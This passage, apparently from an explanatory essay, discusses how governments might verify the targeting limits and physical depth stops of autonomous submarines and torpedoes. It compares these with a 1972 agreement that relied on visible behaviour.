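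This method would have let the owner of the submarine in the strait show within hours, without waiting for the vehicle to return, that it had written a list permitting attacks only on hostile submarines. It would not have proved that the vehicle was running that list, and a government planning a deliberate attack could prepare an innocent list as an alibi. A secure chip aboard could record which version was loaded, but the owner would have built the chip, so other governments might not trust the record. In a crisis, the owner might also refuse to reveal the settings because its other vehicles were using the same ones.

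Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. An inspector can see a depth stop on a torpedo and seal it, and no software update can remove the stop or the seal. The owner could remove them in port after the inspectors leave, but a broken seal would be evidence at the next visit. However, inspectors cannot use a seal on a torpedo to check a program ashore that picks the targets.

The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors, because each crew could see whether the other side kept its distance. Rules for uncrewed aircraft and surface vessels could work the same way if they covered visible behaviour, such as how closely a craft may approach a warship. Compliance would be harder to check for submerged vehicles, because a navy that cannot hear one cannot tell how close it came.
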